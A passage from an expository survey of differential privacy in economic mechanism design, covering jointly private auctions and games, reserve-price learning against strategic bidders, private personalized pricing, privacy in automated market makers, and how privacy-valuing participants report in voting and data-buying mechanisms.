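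A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the equilibrium less exact. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015), a later version of the work, computes equilibria by simulating many rounds of play with noisy payoffs. If there are k actions and each person can change anyone else's payoff by at most about 1/n, the error α is of order k/(ε√n), ignoring logarithms. The possible gain from opting out is then of order ε + k/(ε√n), which is smallest when the two terms are equal, at ε = √k/n^(1/4). For a fixed number of actions, this makes the gain of order n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 people and 0.01 for 100 million. The paper also shows that, at a fixed ε, no jointly private method can bring α much below 1/√n in every such game.

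The 2012 version lets people opt out but assumes that they can't lie to the service. Pai and Roth's survey extends the result to false reports, but *Robust Mediators in Large Games* contains a counterexample. A host has no preference between the beach and the mountains, and the service picks one for the host at random. Every guest gets 0.5 for going to the beach. Sociable guests also get 1 if they end up with the host, and unsociable guests also get 1 if they don't. The service sends sociable guests to the beach, where they get 1 on average, and sends unsociable guests wherever the host isn't. A sociable guest who claims to be unsociable can then do the opposite of the suggestion, always find the host, and get 1.25 on average.

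The host's suggestion doesn't depend on the guest's report, so joint privacy holds with ε = 0. The lie works because the guest's own suggestion reveals the host's location. Kearns and colleagues avoid this problem in congestion games, such as road traffic, where costs depend only on how many people use each road. Their service keeps noisy counts of the drivers on each road, much like the bid counters in the auction, and simulates drivers switching to better routes until few can improve. Each driver's route is then nearly the best reply to the others' actual routes, so knowing more about those routes would hardly help. Reporting honestly and following the suggestion are both nearly optimal, again with an error of order n^(−1/4) for a fixed number of roads.

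### When the protection fails

Joint privacy protects a bidder even if the other bidders compare their results, but it offers no protection once the bidder's own result is known. If bidder 1 in the small auction tells a friend that they got B, the friend can combine this with the price history to narrow down bidder 1's values. Some results are also hard to hide, since anyone can see which oil field a company is drilling.

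If the seller publishes a list of winners, ordinary differential privacy and its lower bounds apply again, and the seller must choose between a poor allocation and an ε too large to give much privacy. *Matching Under Metric Privacy* (2026) mentions related work on matching in networks that distinguishes between releasing a matching outright and representing it only implicitly, as on a billboard.

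When a good has only one copy, bidders may be able to combine their results to learn who won, even if the seller publishes nothing. In an auction of one painting that always sells, bidder i wins exactly when all the others lose. The privacy guarantee applies to the others' combined results, so bidder i's report can change i's own chance of winning by a factor of at most e^ε, just as under ordinary differential privacy. Similarly, if n bidders always receive n different items, any n − 1 of them can compare results and work out what the last one got.

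Leaving some goods unallocated prevents this exact inference but wastes value. Hsu and colleagues prove that, for ε and δ below 0.1, a jointly private mechanism that almost always stays within αn of the best total value must have an α of at least about 1/(16s(s + 1)) in the worst case, where s is the number of copies of each good. That minimum is about 3% for single copies and 0.06% for ten copies. In the single-copy case of their proof, a real bidder wants one of two goods, and a spy places a small value on one of the two, picked at random. A spy who gets the good they want can guess that the real bidder wanted the other one. To prevent this, the mechanism sometimes has to refuse a spy a good that nobody else wants, or give a spy a good that the real bidder values more.

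The price history also reveals what bidders want when there is only one copy of each good. If two bidders want the same one of two goods, its price has to rise far enough to put one of them off. Hsu and colleagues' bound implies that at ε = 0.1, differentially private prices would leave at least 22% of bidders without a good close to their favourite at those prices.

For a single item with a public result, *Differentially Private Diffusion Auction* uses ordinary differential privacy and draws the winner at random. It starts from a version of the exponential mechanism, in which a small ε makes the draw close to a plain lottery.

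### Later work

Later methods handle more general problems of sharing limited resources. *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (Yang, Mushsharat and colleagues, 2026) describes two jointly private methods whose losses are of order 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. One may slightly exceed the resource limits, and the other can handle requests one at a time, but only if they arrive in random order.

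*Solving Positive Linear Programs with Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that, for problems such as allocating advertisements or bandwidth, a method cannot always guarantee both differential privacy and every constraint. Under pure differential privacy, for example, an allocation that a method could produce with one set of budgets must remain a possible result when someone's budget is slightly smaller, even if it would exceed the smaller budget. In some cases a seller can still guarantee the constraints by ruling out in advance every allocation that might break one, but this reduces revenue. *Differentially Private Linear Programming* (2025) presents a method that guarantees the constraints, and in a simulated advertising market its revenue was roughly 20% below the best possible at ε = 2. An earlier method lost only 0.5%, but the budgets were the only part of the constraints it kept private.

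Yang and colleagues study the harder case where requests arrive one by one, in any order, and draw on a shared budget such as a device's battery. A user who gets less than expected can infer that earlier users have run the budget down. Under ordinary (ε,δ)-differential privacy, no algorithm can guarantee more than a share δ of the best possible reward, even over many rounds. Under joint privacy, the guaranteed share can't exceed 1 − (1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1) for the worst sequence of requests, which is about 52.5% at ε = 0.1 with a negligible δ. Over many rounds, their algorithms come close to the best achievable guarantee, apart from a shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

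Most research on private allocation has assumed that participants' values are known from the start. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) compares ways of learning those values privately, for example when an agency decides who should receive aid.

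## Repeated sales and prices learned from past customers

A seller who offers the same kind of good every day can learn the best price from earlier bids, but bidders who expect to come back have a reason to mislead the seller. *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) gives an example in which misleading bids could cost the seller most of the revenue. One bidder arrives each day and gets the item if their bid is at least that day's price. The seller posts 0.50 on day 1, and on each later day posts the single price that would have earned the most from all the bids so far.

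Suppose the bidder on day 1 has a value of 0.80. Bids of 0.80 and 0.50 both win at 0.50, but a bid of 0.80 raises the next price to 0.80, so a bidder who plans to come back would bid 0.50. On day 2, a bidder with a value of 0.40 can't profit from winning at 0.50. An honest bid of 0.40 would make the next price 0.40, but a bid of 0.26 would lower it to 0.26, because two sales at 0.26 earn 0.52, which is more than the 0.50 from one sale at 0.50. On day 3, a bidder with a value of 0.20 can lower the price to 0.18 in the same way. If bidders keep doing this, the price may fall towards zero, however much they value the item.

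Sellers usually measure such losses as regret, the revenue they lose over T rounds compared with the best fixed price chosen in hindsight. Regret is high in this example because a bidder can often lie without losing anything that day, and the lie can greatly change later prices. Huang and colleagues address both problems with a mechanism that uses the tools of differential privacy to keep bids close to values, so that the seller can learn from them. Most of the private mechanisms described so far aim instead to hide bids or to ensure that bidders gain almost nothing from any lie.

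### Random prices and noisy totals

The seller chooses from a grid of prices with step α. With probability α, the seller ignores the past and posts a price drawn at random from the grid. If α = 0.1, the grid has 11 prices from 0 to 1, and each has about a 0.9% chance of being posted this way on any day. A bidder with a value of 0.80 who bids 0.50 misses a gain of 0.20 if the random price is 0.60, and a gain of 0.10 if it is 0.70. The low bid therefore costs the bidder 0.0027 on average. In general, a bid more than 2α away from the bidder's value costs at least α³/2 on average.

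The rest of the time, the seller adds noise to each price's total revenue so far and posts the price with the highest noisy total. The seller needs new totals every day, and the bid from day 1 counts towards all of them, so the seller adds noise to the totals for blocks of days and combines those, as the bid counters do in the private ascending auction. The blocks form a binary tree whose leaves are single days.

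| Total through day | Blocks of days that the seller adds together |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3 |
| 4 | 1–4 |
| 5 | 1–4, 5 |
| 6 | 1–4, 5–6 |
| 7 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 |
| 8 | 1–8 |

Eight blocks are enough to compute all eight totals. The bid from day 3 is included in three of them (3, 1–4 and 1–8). No bid is included in more than four blocks, and no total requires more than three. Doubling the number of days adds only one level to the tree, so each bid is included in at most one more block and each total requires at most one more.

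The tree greatly reduces the noise over long periods. Suppose one bid can change a day's revenue by 1, and the seller uses Gaussian noise. With separate noise on a million daily totals, one bid could change all of them, so Δ₂ is √1,000,000 and each total needs 1,000 times as much noise as a single count. With the tree, a bid enters at most 20 blocks, so each block needs √20 times the noise of a single count. Summing up to 20 blocks multiplies the noise by at most √20 again, so each total has about 20 times the noise of a single count. Over only eight days, the tree is slightly worse, with 3.5 times the noise of a single count, compared with 2.8 times for separate noise.

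The seller also has to track every price on the grid. Huang and colleagues reduce the noise further by building a second tree across prices, which works because a bid of 0.50 counts as a sale at every price up to 0.50.

### When later bids react

Huang and colleagues warn that differentially private totals don't guarantee that one bid has little effect on future sales. The privacy guarantee covers a change to one bid, but in a repeated sale that change can alter later prices, and bidders who face those prices may change their own bids. The bid histories with and without the original change can then differ on every later day. If 1,000 later bids change, the guarantee under the group property weakens from ε to about 1,000ε.

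Their proof avoids this problem by looking at the noisy blocks at the end of the day. The noise makes their contents differentially private with respect to that day's bid. Later prices and other bidders' reactions depend on the bid only through these blocks, so they count as post-processing. The bidder remembers the bid, however, so the proof compares an honest bid with a lie while holding that bidder's plan for later days fixed. It also requires that nobody else sees what happened that day, so it would not hold if the seller published every sale.

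In related problems, private learning can become impossible when the inputs react to the learner's choices. *Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (Asi, Raman and Saha, 2025) studies a learner who picks one of several options in each of T rounds and competes with a benchmark that may switch options S times. When ε is at most √(S/T), or about 0.003 for ten switches in a million rounds, the learner's average loss can still approach the benchmark's if an opponent fixes the inputs in advance. If the opponent can react to the learner's choices, every differentially private method at the same ε has regret proportional to T.

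### What the seller loses

Suppose no bidder takes part on more than τ days. A lie today can then raise that bidder's later gains by less than 2ετ in total. If the seller sets

ε = α³/(4τ),

this equals the α³/2 that a large lie costs, so every bid stays within 2α of the bidder's value. With α = 0.1 and τ = 10, ε is 0.000025, far smaller than a seller would normally choose for privacy alone.

Such a small ε requires a lot of noise, but the noise matters less as the number of rounds grows. Huang and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is of order αT once T is at least τ/α⁴. For a fixed τ, the seller can therefore set α to about T^(−1/4), which gives regret of order T^(3/4). The average loss per round shrinks slowly, and the seller needs 10,000 times as many rounds to cut it to a tenth.

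The guarantee is useful only in a very large market. The price grid and the random prices can each reduce revenue by up to α per round, and bids below value can reduce it by another 2α. At α = 0.1 these losses could reach 0.40 per round, more than the 0.25 that the best price earns when values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At α = 0.01 they are at most 0.04, but with τ = 10 the condition on T requires a billion rounds, before counting the logarithms and constants.

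The same bound holds if the seller posts a price and sees only whether the customer bought. The seller then divides the revenue from each sale by the probability of having posted that price, which gives an estimate that is correct on average.

These results need either a large market, where each bidder appears in only a small share of the rounds, or impatient bidders, who value future gains less than present ones. If a gain on a bidder's next visit is worth only γ times as much as the same gain today, 1/(1 − γ) replaces τ in the formulas, so a bidder with γ = 0.9 has the same effect as one who comes ten times.

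Huang and colleagues note, citing earlier work by Amin and co-authors, that without either assumption no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. Suppose, for example, that the same patient buyer comes every day, with a value that is always 0.1 or always 1. A seller with low regret against the low-value buyer must sell to them almost every day, for at most 0.1 on average. A buyer with a value of 1 can behave in exactly the same way and gain about 0.9 a day. This buyer's best strategy must gain them at least as much, so the seller earns at most about 0.1 a day, when a fixed price of 1 could have earned 1.

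When a buyer discounts the future and has a value that never changes, the seller can do much better without privacy methods. In *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (2026), the seller offers a menu of contracts instead of a single price, which keeps regret at most proportional to how many rounds ahead the buyer effectively looks, however long the sale lasts. Huang and colleagues solve a harder problem, since both the bidders and their values can change from day to day.

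### Several bidders a day

Huang and colleagues extend the method to a seller who has m copies and n bidders each day and wants to learn the best reserve price for a Vickrey auction. One bid can now affect who else wins that day and what they pay, which can change how they bid later. The seller picks the winners with Hsu and colleagues' ascending auction, whose joint differential privacy limits these effects. Bidders must see only their own results. Winners pay the higher of the learned reserve and the auction's approximate Vickrey price.

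The regret is at most αmT if T is at least of order n/(mα^4.5) and m is at least of order √n/α³, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on how often bidders return. At α = 0.1, the condition on m requires more copies than bidders if fewer than a million bidders come each day.

At about the same time, Epasto and co-authors also used differential privacy to limit how much bids differ from bidders' values. According to Huang and colleagues, Epasto's group studied a single round of interaction, so neither result implies the other.

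Reusche and Della Penna (2021), in *Towards Prior-Free Approximately Truthful One-Shot Auction Learning via Differential Privacy*, later applied the one-round approach to auctions designed by neural networks. They trained a network on a single set of bids and added noise during training to limit each bidder's influence on the auction. With five bidders and three items, the largest gain they found from lying fell from 0.34 without noise to 0.15 with moderate noise, then rose to 0.20 with more noise. The lowest revenue fell from 1.99 to 1.71 to 1.19 across the same three settings. They call these results preliminary.

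### Personalized prices

Online shops can charge each customer a different price, based on data such as age, location and past purchases. If the shop keeps learning from its sales, each customer's data can affect the prices later customers see. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Dynamic Personalized Pricing with Demand Learning*, describe how a stranger could exploit this. If a shop raises the price of a medicine when sales go up, a stranger who requests a quote just before and just after a particular customer visits may be able to tell whether that customer bought it, and so learn about their health. The stranger could also pose as customers with various profiles and look for the profile whose price has changed.

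Ordinary differential privacy would also limit how much the price offered to a customer can depend on that customer's data, but personalized pricing needs that dependence. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Wang prove that under this definition, the worst-case regret is proportional to T when ε is below ln 2 (about 0.69) and δ is below 1/4. Regret is the revenue lost compared with a seller who already knows how demand depends on the price and the customer's data. They instead use what they call anticipating differential privacy, which limits how much a customer's data and purchase can change the prices offered to later customers. It is a version of joint differential privacy for customers who arrive one at a time, and it assumes that outsiders can't see the customer's own price.

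Their policy keeps the stored data separate from the step that sets prices:

1. One routine keeps a running record of which combinations of customer data and prices the seller has tried, with Gaussian noise added through a tree.
2. When this record shows that the seller has gathered enough new information, a second routine re-estimates demand. It adds a random term to the function that the estimate maximizes, so that no single customer can move the result far.
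3. For each new customer, the seller combines the latest estimate with that customer's true data. The seller then posts the price with the highest plausible revenue, which leads to more trials of prices whose effects are still uncertain.

The policy must re-estimate demand only rarely, because each new estimate uses the stored data again and adds to the privacy loss. With three variables in the demand model and a million customers, it makes at most 103 estimates.

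If d is the number of variables in the model, the regret is of order √(d³T)/ε for any fixed sequence of customers, leaving out logarithms. If customers are random draws from a sufficiently varied population, it falls to order

d√T + d²/ε².

The part due to privacy then stays the same as the number of customers grows, apart from logarithmic factors. These factors can be very large, because the full formula multiplies d²/ε² by the tenth power of ln(1/δ), and that power is about 250 billion at δ = 10⁻⁶.

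Simulations give a better idea of the actual cost. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Wang simulated offering prices between 0 and 1 to a million customers, each with one personal characteristic. They also tested the simpler approach of adding noise to each customer's data. Multiplying the average losses by a million gives these totals.

| ε | Revenue lost with their policy | Revenue lost with noise on each customer's data |
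|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,980 | 39,300 |
| 0.5 | 1,150 | 39,300 |
| 1 | 560 | 9,530 |

With a million customers, the policy lost about 560 at ε = 1 and about 60 without privacy. Privacy increased the loss about ninefold, although 560 is still small for that many customers. With 100,000 customers, the loss at ε = 1 was already 419, so most of it comes from the early period when the seller knows little. If ε in these tests applies to each of the two routines, as it does in their charts, the total guarantee is 2ε.

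Adding noise to each customer's data works badly because the seller has to add so much of it. Suppose a seller wants the average of 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1 at ε = 1. If the seller adds Laplace noise to every number, the error in the average has a standard deviation of 0.014, compared with 0.00014 if the seller adds noise once, to the average itself.

### Local differential privacy

Noise on each person's data does have one advantage, which is that customers don't have to trust the seller to store their data safely. Local differential privacy makes this a formal requirement. Each customer's data z pass through a randomizer Q before the seller stores them, and for any two possible sets of data z and z′ and every set S of outputs,

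Pr[Q(z) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Q(z′) ∈ S].

The guarantee doesn't depend on how many customers there are, because it applies to each of them separately.

Randomized response is a simple way to meet this condition for a yes-or-no answer, such as whether someone bought an item. At ε = 1, each customer's device reports the true answer with probability 73.1% and the opposite otherwise. If 40% of customers bought, about 45.4% of the reports will be "yes", and the seller can work back from this to 40%. With 10,000 customers, the randomization gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point at ε = 1 and about 10 points at ε = 0.1. If the seller instead kept the true answers and added Laplace noise to the total, the standard deviation at ε = 0.1 would be only 0.14 points.

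Zhao, Jiang and Yu (2024), in *Contextual Dynamic Pricing*, study how local privacy affects regret when demand follows a known type of formula with unknown coefficients. The seller first experiments with prices. Each customer in this period contributes a noisy signal of how the current estimate of the coefficients should change, and the seller never stores the data behind it. The seller then stops experimenting and uses the final estimate to set prices for everyone else. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is of order √(dT) without privacy and d√T/ε with local privacy, where d is the number of customer and product characteristics. Zhao and colleagues prove that no method can achieve better rates.

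A rough calculation explains the rate without privacy. Experimenting on n customers costs the seller revenue of order n. Near the best price, lost revenue grows with the square of the pricing error. After n experiments that square is of order d/n, so the seller loses about Td/n in total on the remaining customers. The sum n + Td/n is smallest at n = √(dT), where it is also of order √(dT). With local privacy, the noise raises d/n to d²/(ε²n), and the same calculation gives d√T/ε.

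For a million customers, with d = 4 and ε = 0.5, these expressions are 2,000 and 8,000. The seller would need 16 times as many customers to bring the average loss per customer back to the level without privacy. If some customers don't mind sharing their true data, the seller can use both kinds of data, and the regret falls between the two rates.

Learning is slower if the seller doesn't know what kind of formula demand follows. In *Differential Privacy in Personalized Pricing with Nonparametric Demand Models*, Chen, Miao and Wang (2021) sort customers into groups with similar characteristics and search for each group's best price. The search divides the price range into quarters, compares noisy revenue at the three points between them, and drops part of the range. An ordinary three-way search compares only two points, but it requires the number of customers from the group who have arrived,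 which local privacy hides.

The following table compares the rates, leaving out logarithms. "Trusted seller" means the seller stores the true data and protects only what later prices reveal. The first row assumes that customers are random draws from a varied population.

| Demand | No privacy | Trusted seller | Local privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known type of formula | √(dT) | d√T + d²/ε² | d√T/ε |
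| Unknown shape | T^((d+2)/(d+4)) | T^((d+2)/(d+4)) + T^(d/(d+4))/ε | T^((d+1)/(d+2))/ε^(2/(d+2)) |

For demand of unknown shape, one characteristic, a million customers and ε = 0.1, the expressions in the second row are about 4,000, 4,100 and 46,000. In a large market, privacy therefore costs the seller little revenue if customers trust the seller with their data, and a lot if they don't. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to improve on these rates.

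### Automated market makers

Some markets have no seller who could keep past trades secret. On a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, people often trade one digital asset for another through a constant function market maker, a program that holds reserves of both assets and accepts any trade that keeps some function of the reserves constant. Suppose it holds 1,000 units each of assets A and B and keeps the product of the two reserves at 1,000,000. A trader who adds 100 B raises the B reserve to 1,100, so the program keeps 909.1 A and gives the trader 90.9 A. The price of A, measured in B, rises from 1 to 1,100/909.1 = 1.21.

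Anyone who sees the price change can calculate the size of the trade. If the product of the reserves is 1,000,000 and the new price is 1.21, the reserve of B is 1,100, up from 1,000, so someone must have paid in 100. Hiding the reserves with zero-knowledge proofs doesn't prevent this, because an observer can still calculate the size from the prices before and after and one trade that the program would accept.

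Traders lose money if others learn of their orders before they go through. Suppose an attacker knows that a trader is about to pay in 100 B, and pays in 100 B first. The attacker gets 90.9 A, and the trader then gets only 75.8 A. The attacker sells the 90.9 A back for 118 B, for a profit of 18 B.

*A Note on Privacy in Constant Function Market Makers* (2021) suggests two remedies, randomizing prices or executing several trades together as a batch. Batching makes traders wait, and it works badly for small traders when one trade is very large. For example, if 100 people each pay in 1 B and trade as a batch, they pay an average of 1.10 B per unit of A. If someone who pays in 100 B joins the batch, everyone pays 1.20 B per unit.

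Chitra, Angeris and Evans (2022), in *Differential Privacy in Constant Function Market Makers*, propose shuffling the trades instead. Shuffling alone isn't enough, as Chitra explains in a forum post, *Differentially Private Uniswap in ETH2*, named after a popular market maker of this kind. If there is one trade of 100 and 99 trades of 1, the trades can go through in 100! different orders, but these produce only 100 different sequences of sizes. An observer only has to work out when the large trade happens. The full method therefore has three steps:

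1. Add Laplace noise to the size of each trade, so that no two are identical.
2. Split large trades into pieces of random size, so that no piece stands out by moving the price sharply.
3. Carry out all the pieces in random order.

With this method, traders may get a worse price than in the original order, though some get a better one. Chitra and colleagues prove that for n trades of broadly similar size, the largest expected change in price is of order log n, multiplied by how strongly trades move the price. According to the forum post, for one trade of size T among T − 1 trades of size 1, the effect on the price is of order log T with their method and order T with batching. For T = 1,000, using natural logarithms and ignoring constant factors, these are about 7 and 1,000.

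The privacy guarantee is much weaker than these figures might suggest. Its ε is of order μ log n plus the size of the largest trade, where n is the number of trades and μ is the most the price can move per unit traded. With 1,000 trades, μ = 0.01 and a largest trade of 50 units, the expression is about 50, and e^50 is more than 10²¹. The definition also treats two lists of trades as neighbours only if their sizes differ by at most one unit in total, so hiding an entire 50-unit trade would require a guarantee 50 times stronger. The protection may be better in practice, but Chitra and colleagues did not test it numerically.

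Their method also assumes that the computer that puts the trades in sequence is honest, since it sees every trade. The random numbers could instead come from the blockchain. They would become public afterwards, so the result wouldn't strictly be differentially private, but an attacker still couldn't predict the sequence in time to trade ahead of a large trade. In *Selling Privacy in Blockchain Transactions*, a study of auctions that sell access to private transactions, Chionas, Krysta and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of only two works that had used differential privacy for trades with these market makers.

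Another approach is to carry out every trade at its true size and add noise only to the size the public sees. In a reply to the forum post, Bo Waggoner describes doing this for prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. If someone buys 5 shares, the market maker delivers 5, announces 5 plus a random number, and covers the difference. The announced number moves the price, so other traders can profit by pushing the price back. Waggoner adds that a 2018 paper with Raf Frongillo shows how to limit these profits.

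The market maker has to pay for this noise. *The Privacy Subsidy in Market Microstructure* (2026) calculates this subsidy for a program that sets prices from a noisy total of recent trades but settles those trades at their true size. The subsidy grows with the square of the noise at first, and later in proportion to it. Batching without added noise needs no subsidy, though it can still give small traders a worse price.

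*The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) proves that if a market maker adds noise to protect traders' privacy and has a limit on its total loss, e^ε must grow faster than linearly with the number of trades. The privacy guarantee must therefore weaken as trading continues, however the market maker chooses the noise.

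## When privacy changes what participants want to do

A second-price auction is truthful for bidders who care only about the item and the money. Nissim and Xiao, in *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy*, point out that a bidder who also cares about privacy may lie or stay away, because the winner's payment reveals the second-highest bid. They write a participant's utility as v − λ, where v is the gain from the outcome and λ is the harm from what the outcome reveals. Differential privacy makes λ small by reducing each report's influence on the outcome, but that influence is often the only reason to report honestly.

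### A private and truthful mechanism that invites lies

*Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?* (Xiao, 2012) studies a city that wants to build one hospital on a straight road, as close as possible to its residents on average. The best site is the median of their locations, and choosing the median of the reported locations is exactly truthful. A resident to the left of the median can move it only by reporting a location to its right, which pushes the hospital further away.

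To make the choice private, the city divides the road into short stretches, adds noise to the number of residents in each, and takes the median of the noisy counts. The mechanism is still exactly truthful, because any noise acts like a group of extra residents whose reports nobody can change. To avoid negative counts, the city adds the same number to every count beforehand, because raising negative counts to zero instead could break the proof.

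Suppose the city also publishes the noisy counts for other agencies to use. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, which already covers the counts, or change anyone's trip to the hospital. But Xiao proves that honesty can stop being the best choice if residents care about the leak. When nearly everyone lives at one end of the road, the benefit of an honest report shrinks exponentially as the population grows, while the leak stays of order ε. A resident who always reports the crowded end avoids the leak and loses almost nothing.

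Even in a small example, a report can affect its sender's privacy far more than it affects the outcome. Suppose 1,000 residents choose between two sites, 900 prefer site A, and the city adds Laplace noise of scale 20 to the difference between the counts. Switching one report changes the chosen site with probability about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. But if the city publishes the noisy difference, the same switch always shifts that number by 2, which at this noise scale gives a privacy loss of ε = 0.1.

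Xiao also proves a broader result, that a published summary which accurately answers a rich set of counting questions must leak a substantial amount about at least one participant, either in the actual dataset or in one that differs from it in a small share of entries.

### Four ways to price a leak

These results depend on how the model calculates the cost of a leak. In 2011, Ghosh and Roth used the simplest formula, vε, where v is now the price a person puts on each unit of ε. This fits the earlier example of the oil company, whose expected profit from later negotiations could change by a share of at most about ε. A bidder with v = $200 would join an auction with ε = 0.1 only if they expected to gain at least $20.

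This formula may greatly overstate the harm, because differential privacy only sets an upper limit on it. The formula also assigns the same harm whatever a person reports, so the harm can keep people from participating but can't give them a reason to lie.

In an earlier version of the hospital paper, Xiao measured the loss of privacy by mutual information, the number of bits by which the outcome reduces uncertainty about a person's type. Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky objected with an example that Pai and Roth retell. Suppose sandwich preferences are embarrassing, half of all people prefer rye bread and half prefer wheat, and a café gives people whatever they ask for. An honest order reveals one bit. Choosing by coin toss reduces that to zero, but the customer gets the wrong bread half the time. An observer sees a random sandwich in both cases and can't tell the two customers apart, so the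 coin toss gains the customer nothing.

Chen, Chong and colleagues (2011), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, add that mutual information treats all bits alike, although people may mind revealing the first digit of their salary much more than the last. Xiao's 2012 version uses a more general measure of privacy harm, but still assumes that a report unrelated to the truth causes none. The sandwich objection therefore applies to the hospital too. An observer who expects honest reports would draw the same conclusion from a false report of the crowded end as from a true one.

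Chen and colleagues instead let the privacy cost depend on the outcome that occurs. For each outcome, they take the largest ratio between its probabilities under any two reports the person could make. In the simplest case, the cost is at most v times the logarithm of that ratio, so it is close to zero for an outcome that was almost equally likely whatever the person reported. The effect can also be a benefit, since some leaked information reflects well on the person.

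This measure assumes that small changes in beliefs do little harm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a small change can move a job applicant down one place in a ranking, and that the applicant can lose the job as a result. Like differential privacy, the measure also leaves out what other people's reports reveal about a participant, as when everyone in a precinct votes the same way.

Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky make the weakest assumption, that the harm is at most vε. This allows for any kind of harm, including the lost job, but makes honest reporting much harder to guarantee.

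### Why an honest vote can survive

Chen and colleagues show that, under their per-outcome measure, voters can still be honest in an election between two candidates, A and B. The organizer subtracts B's votes from A's, adds whole-number Laplace noise, and publishes only the winner. Switching a vote changes the difference by 2, so ε-differential privacy requires noise of scale 2/ε. The paper uses a scale of 1/ε, which gives 2ε-differential privacy.

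To see why honesty is best, fix the noise and everyone else's votes, then compare an honest vote with a lie.

- If both lead to the same winner, the voter's gain and privacy cost are the same too, because the cost depends on the winner and the voting rule but not on the vote cast.
- If they lead to different winners, the honest vote elects the voter's favourite. With v = 1, the privacy effect of either result lies between −ε and ε, so lying can improve it by at most 2ε.

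Voting honestly is therefore best if the candidates differ in value to the voter by more than 2vε, which is 2ε when v = 1. A voter with v = $200 who values one candidate's win at $50 more than the other's will vote honestly if ε is below 0.125. If leaks can only hurt the voter, the privacy effect has half the range, so ε can be twice as large.

The argument holds even in a one-sided race. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the other 999 voters favour A by 650 to 349. If a supporter of A votes for B, B's chance of winning rises by about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. The lie therefore barely harms the voter, but it also barely reduces their expected privacy cost, because a vote has a noticeable privacy cost only if B wins. If the voter instead faced a fixed privacy cost of 0.1 that a lie could remove, they would lie. The argument would also fail if the noisy vote difference were published, since every vote shifts that number.

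Abstaining can only help a voter's less preferred candidate, so the same condition makes voting the better choice. Voters are still harmed by lost privacy, but with v = 1 this harm totals at most nε for n voters. The noise reduces the average number of voters who get their preferred winner by less than 1/ε. With 10,000 voters and ε = 0.01, each of these two losses is at most 100, compared with a total value of at least 5,000 from electing the more popular candidate.

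A voter who is indifferent between the candidates has no reason to vote honestly under this rule. Chen and colleagues solve this problem with payments in a noisy version of VCG. To limit what the payments reveal, the organizer publishes the differences in total value only for outcomes that came close to winning. But ε must be very small, below about 0.012 with two outcomes, values in whole dollars up to $10 and v = 1.

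### When only a limit on the cost is known

The election proof relies on the privacy cost depending on the outcome, not on the report. If the designer knows only that this cost is at most vε, a lie might reduce it by up to vε without changing the outcome. The designer then has to penalize lying directly, for example with the lottery described earlier.

Nissim and Xiao apply it to selling a digital good at one of 100 prices, from $0.01 to $1, with a probability η that the seller picks the price at random. Bids are binding, and buyers gain an extra half cent of value from getting the good, which gives them a reason to buy at a price exactly equal to their value. When the price is random, understating or overstating a value by one cent changes whether the buyer gets the good with probability 1/100, and then costs at least half a cent, or $0.00005 on average. Honesty is best if

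(2 + v)ε < 0.00005η.

Here 2ε bounds what a buyer could gain by lying to change the private price, and vε bounds how much the lie could reduce the buyer's privacy loss. With v = 1 and η = 5%, ε must be below about 0.0000008. The general bound on revenue lost in the private branch is then about $18 million. If values are spread evenly, the seller needs nearly 2 billion buyers for this bound to fall to 4% of the best revenue. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, though they suggest that a designer benefits greatly from knowing how leaks cause harm.

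Buyers with a very high v may still lie. Each can reduce the seller's revenue by at most about $1, so the mechanism can tolerate a few of them. Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky show that for many distributions of v, almost everyone will report honestly.

### Buying data when the asking price is revealing

Ghosh and Roth used the cost vε to design auctions in which a surveyor buys people's data. The surveyor wants to know how many of n people have some trait and can check each person's answer, but doesn't know how much each person would charge for the loss of privacy. The surveyor buys from the people who ask the least and pays them all according to the lowest asking price among those left out. As in a second-price auction, sellers can't raise their payment by exaggerating their costs.

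Suppose there are 1,000 people and the surveyor wants an estimate within 100 of the true number with probability 2/3. Using Nissim and Xiao's formulas, the surveyor buys from 937 people and sets ε to 1/63. If the next person has v = $500, each seller gets $500/63, or $7.94, and the total bill is about $7,440.

This auction protects the answers but not the asking prices, which may be just as revealing. Someone who asks a high price to take part in a survey about AIDS is more likely to have the disease. Ghosh and Roth proved that if the privacy guarantee must also cover the asking prices, no mechanism of this kind can give a useful estimate and pay everyone enough to take part. This is impossible because turning someone away also reveals something about their price. A person with an enormous v therefore needs compensation even if the surveyor doesn't use their answer, and no finite payment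 is enough for every possible v.

Fleischer and Lyu avoid this result by assuming that the surveyor knows how asking prices are distributed among people with and without the trait. The surveyor then sets a payment for each group so that the same share of each accepts. Suppose v is spread evenly from $0 to $100 for people without the trait and from $0 to $500 for people with it. At ε = 0.1, 80% of each group accepts offers of $8 and $40, respectively, so whether someone accepts reveals nothing about the trait. The payment has to stay confidential because its size reveals which group the person is in.

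The method depends on the surveyor's assumptions being right. If v actually runs up to $1,000 for people with the trait, only 40% of them will accept $40. If 20% of the population has the trait, the surveyor will then estimate that only 10% does. An observer who learns that someone refused can also raise their estimate of the probability that this person has the trait from 20% to 43%.

Ligett and Roth's mechanism doesn't need known distributions, but it doesn't compensate everyone. A surveyor stops people at random and offers them a payment to take part. They can refuse the offer but can't avoid receiving it. Refusing also reveals something about them, and they get nothing for it. Because refusing would hurt them too, some people accept less than their full privacy cost, which helps the surveyor. If too few people accept, the surveyor raises the offer and tries a fresh sample, repeating this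 until nearly everyone accepts. For an estimate within 10 percentage points, the first sample alone has 10,000 people.

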